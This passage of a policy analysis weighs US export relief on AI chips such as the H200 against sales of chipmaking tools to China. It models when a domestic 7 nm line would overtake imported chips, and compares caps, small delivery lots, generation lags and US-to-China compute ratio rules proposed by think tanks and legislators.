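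HBM could also stop being the main limit before the line wears out. Epoch AI expects China's HBM supply to grow quickly after 2026. If Huawei then puts more processing silicon beside each gigabyte of memory, the bottleneck could move back to SMIC's wafers. A line ordered at the end of 2026 would deliver its first accelerators in the spring of 2029, when the line might be more useful than it would be today.

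Packaging is a smaller obstacle. Chinese companies have decades of experience in assembling chips, which Epoch AI counts as one of the country's strengths. But a failed package wastes both good silicon and good memory. In one calculation, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work, which would cut the line's output by a fifth.

The shortage also complicates any policy that relaxes controls only on "finished chips", because HBM is itself a finished chip. At $15 a gigabyte, which is within the usual price range given in Epoch AI's notes on chip sales, $12 billion would buy enough HBM for about eight million Ascend 950s with 96 gigabytes each. If Chinese fabs could supply the silicon, those accelerators would provide about four million H100-equivalents, nine times as much as the H200s. If memory were twice as expensive, the same money would still provide more than four times as much.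 Relaxing controls on HBM could therefore add more computing power than the same spending on Nvidia's accelerators, and much sooner than a new production line would.

### When the line overtakes the chips

Let M be the number of H100-equivalents the buyer gets from finished chips, F the number the line adds each year, and L the delay in years before its first output. While both sets of chips are still working, the line catches up after

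t = L + M / F

In the main case, the line makes 1.5 million H100-equivalents in its first year, so it matches the 444,000 H200s in less than four months. Building the line and processing the first wafers take up almost all of the 33 months before the crossover. The table starts from a line with a 20% yield and plenty of memory, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Time until the line overtakes the H200s |
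|---|---|
| Main case | 2 years 9 months |
| Yield of 60% | 2 years 6 months |
| Line costs half as much, as CSET's figure implies | 2 years 7 months |
| Construction takes one year | 1 year 9 months |
| Construction takes four years | 4 years 9 months |
| Only 5,000 wafers a month in the first year of production | 3 years 5 months |
| Extra memory for only 240,000 accelerators a year | 6 years |
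| No extra memory | Never |

Tripling the yield brings the date forward by less than three months, while two more years of construction delay it by two years. The slow start is realistic, since heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* says that Hua Hong, SMIC's largest Chinese rival, expects to make only several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026.

The case with 240,000 accelerators a year assumes that the buyer finds as much extra HBM as Huawei is expected to get from Chinese suppliers in 2026. The line then nearly matches the H200s after six years and overtakes them because the buyer retires them. If the buyer kept the H200s running longer, the line would overtake them a little later.

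Running costs hardly affect the crossover date. By the time the line catches up in the main case, it has made about 890,000 accelerators. Their memory and the cost of running the fab add roughly $1.7 billion to the line's total cost. Spending that sum on more H200s instead would delay the crossover by about two weeks. But if the line kept running at full capacity, memory alone would cost more than $8 billion a year, and the original $12 billion would soon be a small part of the total.

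### When the rest of the world keeps buying

The buyer's stock of finished chips stays at M until the buyer retires them. The stock of chips made by the line grows by F each year and levels off at F multiplied by the life of an accelerator. With a six-year life and a 20% yield, it levels off at 18 million H100-equivalents. The ratio between the two stocks doesn't depend on how many chips anyone else buys.

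Both purchases provide a shrinking share of the world's computing power, because the world's stock has been multiplying while a fixed line adds the same amount each year. The next table assumes a world stock of 53 million H100-equivalents at the time of purchase (the earlier estimate for the end of 2026) and a line with a 20% yield and enough memory.

| Years after purchase | H200s, world stock grows 2.5-fold a year | Line, world stock grows 2.5-fold a year | H200s, world stock grows 1.3-fold a year | Line, world stock grows 1.3-fold a year |
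|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0 | 0.6% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.003% | 0 | 2% |

If a production line makes chips at a steady rate and the world's stock of chips grows by a factor of g each year, the line's share of that stock peaks 1 / ln g years after its first output. That is 13 months if the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, and almost four years if it grows 1.3-fold. A machine that lasts for decades can therefore lose most of its importance within a few years if its owner can't add capacity.

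The world's stock can't plausibly grow 2.5-fold a year for a decade, since it would end up more than 9,000 times as large. Tools are therefore likely to keep more of their strategic value than they would if that growth continued. How much more depends on when growth slows, and the line could reach 3% of the world's total in five years only if growth slowed soon.

Long-lived tools can also matter to a buyer who needs a certain amount of computing rather than a large share of the total, but finished chips can be used sooner. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in the earlier example, the H200s would be able to do a job that needs a million H100-equivalents today within about a year, long before the line had made anything. For a job that needs 100 million today, it would be almost five years before the H200s could do it and about three and a half before the line's chips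 could. In this example, the line's chips could do the job sooner only if it needs more than about nine million H100-equivalents at today's efficiency.

The line matters most if it helps its owner build more lines. Practice lowers the cost of each chip, and the machines can serve as models for copies. Patel and colleagues say Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of tools, some to equip its own fabs and some to take apart and replicate. According to TrendForce, China wants to raise its output of 7 nm and 5 nm wafers fivefold within one to two years. Even if that took two years, output would grow about 2.2-fold a year, close to the recent growth of the world's computing power. If China could sustain that rate with machines it had made itself, its share would no longer shrink as the table shows.

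### Which controls take effect first

A common rule of thumb is that controls on AI chips start to affect a country's AI systems within one to two years, while controls on equipment take about five. A company needs roughly six to twelve months to buy and install chips, then another six to eighteen to develop a model with them. The delays in the worked comparison are similar. The H200s could contribute to a new model after one to two and a half years. The line's accelerators would contribute after about three and a half to five years if installation and model development took the same time. Both sets of chips could be used sooner to run an existing model, but a line ordered now would still come too late to affect a contest decided in 2027 or 2028.

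The same delays apply when relief ends. A ban on further chip sales starts to slow the buyer's growth almost at once, but a ban on further equipment sales may have little visible effect for two years or more, because production lines the buyer has already equipped are still starting up. American officials might see Chinese output rise after they restore the controls and wrongly conclude that the controls have failed.

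But if the bargain collapses in its first year, selling finished chips could be harder to reverse than selling tools. All 444,000 H200s might be in Chinese data centres by then, while the new line would still be under construction. A fab with lithography machines but without some of its etching or inspection tools can't produce 7 nm chips, and Fujian Jinhua's new memory fab stopped work when American toolmakers withdrew their engineers. China would have a better chance of finishing a line today, because it could fill some of the gaps with domestic or second-hand machines, or move the imported ones into fabs that are already running.

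The buyer can also prepare for the ban. Patel and colleagues say that Japanese and Dutch restrictions have often come six months after American ones or not at all, and that Chinese companies have used such gaps to order years' worth of equipment. Buyers can stockpile memory even faster. Samsung sent about seven million stacks of HBM to China in the month between when the December 2024 controls were announced and when they took full effect. At eight stacks each, that was enough for about 875,000 of Huawei's 910Cs.

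## Which terms would keep chip relief reversible, and who favours what?

A government that relaxes its controls on finished chips can still decide how many to sell, how fast to deliver them, which models to allow and how much total computing power China may hold. These terms determine what China keeps if sales stop. American analysts disagree about which terms to set, partly because some want the largest possible lead over China and others would settle for a comfortable one.

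### A cap on quantity

A cap on sales limits how many chips China can keep, no matter when the bargain collapses. The Bureau of Industry and Security included a loose cap in its H200 rule of January 2026. A company may sell China up to half as many chips as it has shipped to American customers. Because the limit applies to total sales rather than to each month or year, a company that had already sold four million chips at home could in principle send two million to China at once. Officials still have to approve each licence. The seller must also certify that its exports won't delay any American order, which could hold sales well below the cap when chips are scarce.

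Counting chips is also a poor way to limit computing power. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examines the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia was then planning for China. The B30A would have been more than 12 times as powerful as the H20, so a limit of 100,000 chips would have allowed more than 12 times as much computing power if China bought B30As instead of H20s. A cap in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power, would set the same limit whichever chip China bought.

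### Delivery in small lots

Suppose a deal lets China import 1.2 million H200s over a year, starting at the end of 2026, but collapses after three months. Without any relief, Chinese data centres would hold about 2.9 million H100-equivalents by then, assuming, as earlier, that they start with 2.7 million and Huawei adds 900,000 a year. The table assumes each lot arrives at the start of its period and goes straight into use.

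| Delivery schedule | Chips delivered when sales stop | As a share of what China would otherwise have | Chip-months of use by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shipment | 1.2 million | 41% | 3.6 million |
| Two half-yearly shipments | 600,000 | 21% | 1.8 million |
| Monthly lots of 100,000 | 300,000 | 10% | 600,000 |

With monthly lots, China keeps a quarter as many chips as it would from a single shipment and has done a sixth as much computing with them. It would also lose 900,000 undelivered chips by breaking the deal, whereas a buyer that received everything on the first day would lose none. But if the deal lasts the full year, China receives the same number of chips under either schedule.

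Officials also need time to notice a breach and agree on a response. If v chips arrive each month, the breach comes after t months and the response takes another d months, China keeps about

v × (t + d)

A two-month delay in the decision would raise the total in the example from 300,000 chips to 500,000. Moving from monthly to weekly lots would reduce the total by less than one month's deliveries, so deciding quickly matters more than using smaller lots. If officials had to release each lot after the laboratory test that the H200 rule already requires, deliveries would stop by default whenever officials could not agree.

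### Why buyers order early

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by April 2026. That was more than all the computing power in China's data centres at the end of 2025, and at $27,000 a chip it would have cost at least $54 billion. The orders don't prove that anyone was stockpiling. Demand for AI was growing fast, and a customer that expects to receive only part of its order has reason to ask for too much. But a buyer that fears a new ban clearly gains from buying early. Buying a chip a year before it is needed pays off if

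q × s > h

where q is the chance that sales stop in the meantime, s is the extra cost of replacing the chip after a ban, and h is the cost of holding it for a year. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan in late October, about three times its price a year earlier. If a ban tripled the price of a $27,000 chip, s would be $54,000. If a year's delay cost the owner 40% of the purchase price (an invented figure), h would be $10,800. The buyer should then order early if it puts the chance of a ban above 20%. All three rounds of permitted sales since 2022 have ended or dwindled, so few Chinese companies would put it lower. A company that can use the chips immediately loses much less by buying early and should do so even if a ban seems unlikely.

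Monthly limits remove most of this advantage, because buyers who order early don't get their chips early. The limits would have to stay in force during any notice period, or buyers would use that time to stockpile, as they did with high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

### A lag behind the newest generation

The second Trump administration reportedly planned to sell China chips about 18 months behind the state of the art. A lag shortens the time a chip remains useful for training the largest models. Modern designs are used in frontier training for a median of 3.9 years after release, so a chip sold 18 months after release has about 2.4 years left, and one sold after three years has about 11 months.

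A lag does little to limit total computing power, because a buyer can compensate for weaker chips by buying more of them. The B30A would have had half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at about half the price, and IFP estimates that a training cluster built from B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from B300s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have since ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the US controls, according to AsiaOne. At list price, those orders total over $35 billion, enough to buy 1.3 million H200s.

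A rule that only requires exported chips to lag behind the American frontier also lets China buy better chips every time Nvidia releases a new generation. The H200 rule avoids this by setting fixed limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, and covering only chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026. Unless officials change the rule, the chips it allows will fall further behind the frontier with each new generation.

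Phillips-Robins and Tan would set the limit at the level of the best chips Chinese companies sell in commercial quantities. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, made a similar proposal in an August 2025 letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He would allow sales of chips at most marginally better than China's best, judged on processing performance, performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed of the links between chips. The H200, about a third faster than Huawei's 910C, would probably fail that test.

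Under either proposal, an imported chip would do little that a Chinese one could not. But as long as China can't make enough chips of its own, even an import no better than a Chinese chip adds to the country's total computing power, so both proposals include a limit on the total.

### A ratio of American to Chinese computing power

If the United States has U units of computing power and China has C, a rule that the American stock must be at least r times the Chinese one allows exports of

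X = U / r − C

The answer depends heavily on which computing power counts as Chinese. In December 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) estimated the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75%, which would be 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. The next table combines that figure with the earlier estimates of China's stock.

| What counts as China's stock | Size (H100-equivalents) | US-to-China ratio | Exports allowed at 8 to 1 | Exports allowed at 10 to 1 |
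|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, leaving out smuggled ones | 1 million | 15 to 1 | 875,000 | 500,000 |
| All chips in China, including smuggled ones | 1.8 million | 8 to 1 | 75,000 | None |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 5 to 1 | None | None |

Officials who agreed on a ratio of 10 to 1 could therefore still disagree about whether to sell half a million chips or none. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the ratio in April 2026 between 9 and 12 to 1. Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to estimate it every year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that those agencies aren't set up for this kind of commercial intelligence, and that a mistake would affect a whole year of orders.

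Such a mistake lasts longer when the United States is adding chips more slowly. Suppose officials believe the ratio is 10 to 1 when it is 8 to 1, then discover the error and stop sales. If the American stock grows 2.5-fold a year and China's stays the same, the ratio returns to 10 to 1 in about three months. If the American stock grows only 1.3-fold a year, it takes ten months.

Fast growth in the American stock also makes a ratio rule more generous every year. The table below assumes that the United States keeps 75% of the world's stock, that the world's stock grows as projected earlier, and that China's own stock grows only through Huawei's production.

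| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American stock | 15 million | 40 million | 103 million |
| China's stock without relief | 1.8 million | 2.7 million | 3.6 million |
| Total imports allowed at 10 to 1 | None | 1.3 million | 6.7 million |
| Total imports allowed at 8 to 1 | 75,000 | 2.3 million | 9.2 million |

Under a 10-to-1 ratio rule, imports could make up nearly two-thirds of China's computing power by the end of 2027. If sales then stopped, the United States would have about 23 times as much computing power as China a year later, so its relative lead would recover quickly. But China would keep 6.7 million chips it would not otherwise have had, and it could use them for surveillance or any other work that needs only a fixed amount of computing. A ratio rule protects against that only if it comes with an absolute cap.

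### How large a lead is enough?

American policy once allowed the technology sold to China to improve, as long as it stayed behind the most advanced. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* calls this the "sliding scale" and cites a 2002 government review that supported selling China older chipmaking tools while reserving advanced ones for allies. Phillips-Robins and Tan say the aim was a lead of one to two generations. When the first Trump administration restricted equipment sales in 2018, it blocked only a few of the newest tools and targeted specific companies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned the approach in 2022 and said the United States would "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

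A government that wants only a relative lead can sell chips to China without losing strategically while the lead is wide enough, but one that wants the largest possible lead loses something with every sale. It would need China to offer something worth more in return.

ITIF, an innovation-policy think tank, would ease the controls on chips and keep those on equipment. Its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (May 2025) argues that American chipmakers need sales in large markets to pay for research, and that a ban sends their Chinese customers to Huawei. It supports the joint American, Dutch and Japanese controls on advanced chipmaking tools because it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Ben Thompson of Stratechery favours a similar combination. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) also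 favours selling China capable chips, though not the best ones. It warns that Huawei's phones and other devices, which are popular in much of the world, could lead customers abroad to choose Huawei's AI chips as well if those become good enough.

Phillips-Robins and Tan treat the Trump administration's decision to sell chips as settled and try to limit the damage. Their target of 8 or 9 to 1, slightly below the current ratio, would allow significant exports and keep some Chinese developers on American hardware. Moolenaar would stop sales whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1 and resume them when it recovers. He too wants Chinese companies to stay dependent on American chips, but fears that chips much better than Huawei's would help them compete with American AI developers and cloud companies.

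IFP opposes any sale of advanced chips to China. It estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if Washington banned exports and stopped smuggling, 11.7 times as much with a ban and some smuggling, and four times as much if Nvidia sold B30As in moderate numbers. In the most extreme case, China would gain slightly more than the United States. These ratios cover one year's new chips, so they can't be compared directly with Moolenaar's 10 to 1, which covers all the computing power each country has. IFP also points out that when factories can't meet demand, a chip sold to China may be one that an American customer doesn't get, so a sale can reduce the American gain as well as increase China's.

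IFP, CNAS and the American Enterprise Institute all want tighter controls on equipment, because imported immersion lithography machines let China make its own AI chips. CNAS would ask Germany, which supplies lithography optics, and South Korea, which supplies high-bandwidth memory, to join the Dutch and Japanese controls. It accepts that toolmakers in allied countries would bear most of the cost while American chipmakers and AI companies benefited.

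That imbalance explains much of the opposition to the MATCH Act, which would press allies to adopt American limits on equipment. JPMorgan estimates that the bill could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says allies should agree on export controls through consultation. Senator Pete Ricketts, who leads the push for the bill, says keeping advanced tools out of China is necessary to hold back its chip industry.

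Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who advises companies on China, would narrow the controls on both chips and equipment. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, he criticises the October 2022 rules for treating 14 and 16 nm chips as advanced when leading companies were already making 5 nm ones. He would update the limits regularly as technology improves, which would bring back something like the sliding scale.

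Renting computing power to China would be easier to reverse than any of these sales, because the chips stay with the data centre's operator. Janet Egan of CNAS recommends in Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* that Washington look to cloud computing, AI models and applications if it wants lasting leverage. Moolenaar would let Chinese customers rent chips from American cloud companies, but would apply the same performance limit as for sales, require records of each job and ban frontier training.

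### Do chip sales slow China's own chip industry?

ITIF and Brookings argue that a shortage of American chips helps Huawei because it gives the company more customers and gives Beijing more reason to invest. If they are right, continued sales of American chips would keep China dependent on them, and a later ban would hurt China more.

Sales would have this effect now only if Huawei could make more chips when it had more customers, but its main limit is supply. IFP estimates that in 2025 the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times as much capacity for advanced processors as China, after adjusting for quality, and that China made almost no high-bandwidth memory. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing was rationing SMIC's production to put Huawei's orders first, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, it loses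 little when its customers also buy from Nvidia.

ITIF's main evidence is that Huawei moved production of its Ascend chips to mainland China after American restrictions and kept improving them. But IFP reports that, as of October 2025, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found processor dies made by TSMC. Much of Huawei's apparent progress therefore depended on foreign-made dies.

Chip sales may do more to slow Chinese software. DeepSeek made its failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips at Beijing's insistence, and a company with plenty of Nvidia chips has little reason of its own to spend months fixing Huawei's software. Egan doubts that dependence on Nvidia would last. She compares an AI chip to a generator, whose maker has no control over what the owner powers with it, and notes that Google and Anthropic have moved much of their training away from Nvidia. Their experience shows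 that engineers can overcome the software problem, but it is less encouraging for Chinese companies because Google and Anthropic had large numbers of good alternative chips.

Beijing also limits how much of the market American companies can take. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for running models. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing puts a home market for Chinese chipmakers ahead of access to Nvidia's superior chips.

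The residual-advantage formula shows how far imports would have to reduce Huawei's output to cancel China's gain from them. Suppose China imports a million H200s, and Huawei would otherwise make 900,000 H100-equivalents a year for the next three years. If the imports reduced Huawei's output by 10%, China would lose 270,000 H100-equivalents of production and still be 730,000 ahead, ignoring failures. Huawei's output would have to fall by 37% for the advantage to disappear. A fall that large is unlikely while Beijing is rationing factory capacity in Huawei's favour.

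Dependence therefore makes chip sales only slightly easier to reverse for now. That could change if Chinese factories catch up with demand around the end of the decade, because Huawei would then have unsold chips and could lose income to an American competitor.

### Do tool sales slow Chinese toolmakers?

Critics of equipment controls make a similar argument about chipmaking tools. ASML has used it against the MATCH Act, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Triolo argues that the controls have already had the effect it predicts, and that Chinese toolmakers now compete with American ones outside China too.

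CSIS tested the claim using the accounts of China's eight largest listed toolmakers. Their research spending grew very quickly from 2015, before the main American controls, and growth slowed slightly after 2021. If the controls had caused the boom, growth should have been slower before them and faster afterwards. Beijing had also set its goals long before the controls, calling in 2015 for domestic immersion lithography machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030.

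CSIS suggests two explanations for the slowdown. The controls of 2022 and 2023 may have deprived Chinese toolmakers of foreign parts and advice, or Chinese fabs may have bought so many foreign machines in advance that they temporarily needed fewer domestic ones. The second explanation supports the critics, because imports would then reduce orders for Chinese toolmakers, at least for a while. CSIS's data end before the later jump in Chinese toolmakers' market share. Beijing's quota for domestic equipment may also help explain that jump.

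Open trade doesn't guarantee dependence either. China came to dominate production of solar cells and the machines that make them, even though America had no export controls on that equipment. Chipmaking tools are much harder to copy, so imports might hold back Chinese toolmakers for longer.

Fear of controls can have as much effect as the controls themselves. In 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it, the Chinese memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. The campaign involved more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to sell tools as part of a reversible bargain. A more believable threat to stop sales gives Chinese fabs more reason to support domestic toolmakers while sales continue, and carrying it out would confirm that they were right to do so.

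Tool sales give Washington leverage through servicing, and they might also make it easier to spot a breach of a deal. Triolo says American companies lost much of their insight into China's chip industry when the 2022 rules forced them to pull their staff out of Chinese fabs. If engineers returned, they might notice a fab's violations sooner.

Small lots could help here too. If licences for parts and servicing lasted only a few months, China would keep the machines after a collapse but would soon need supplies it could no longer buy. The schedule would have to cover spare parts from the start, because CSIS found that Chinese fabs had been buying those early as well.
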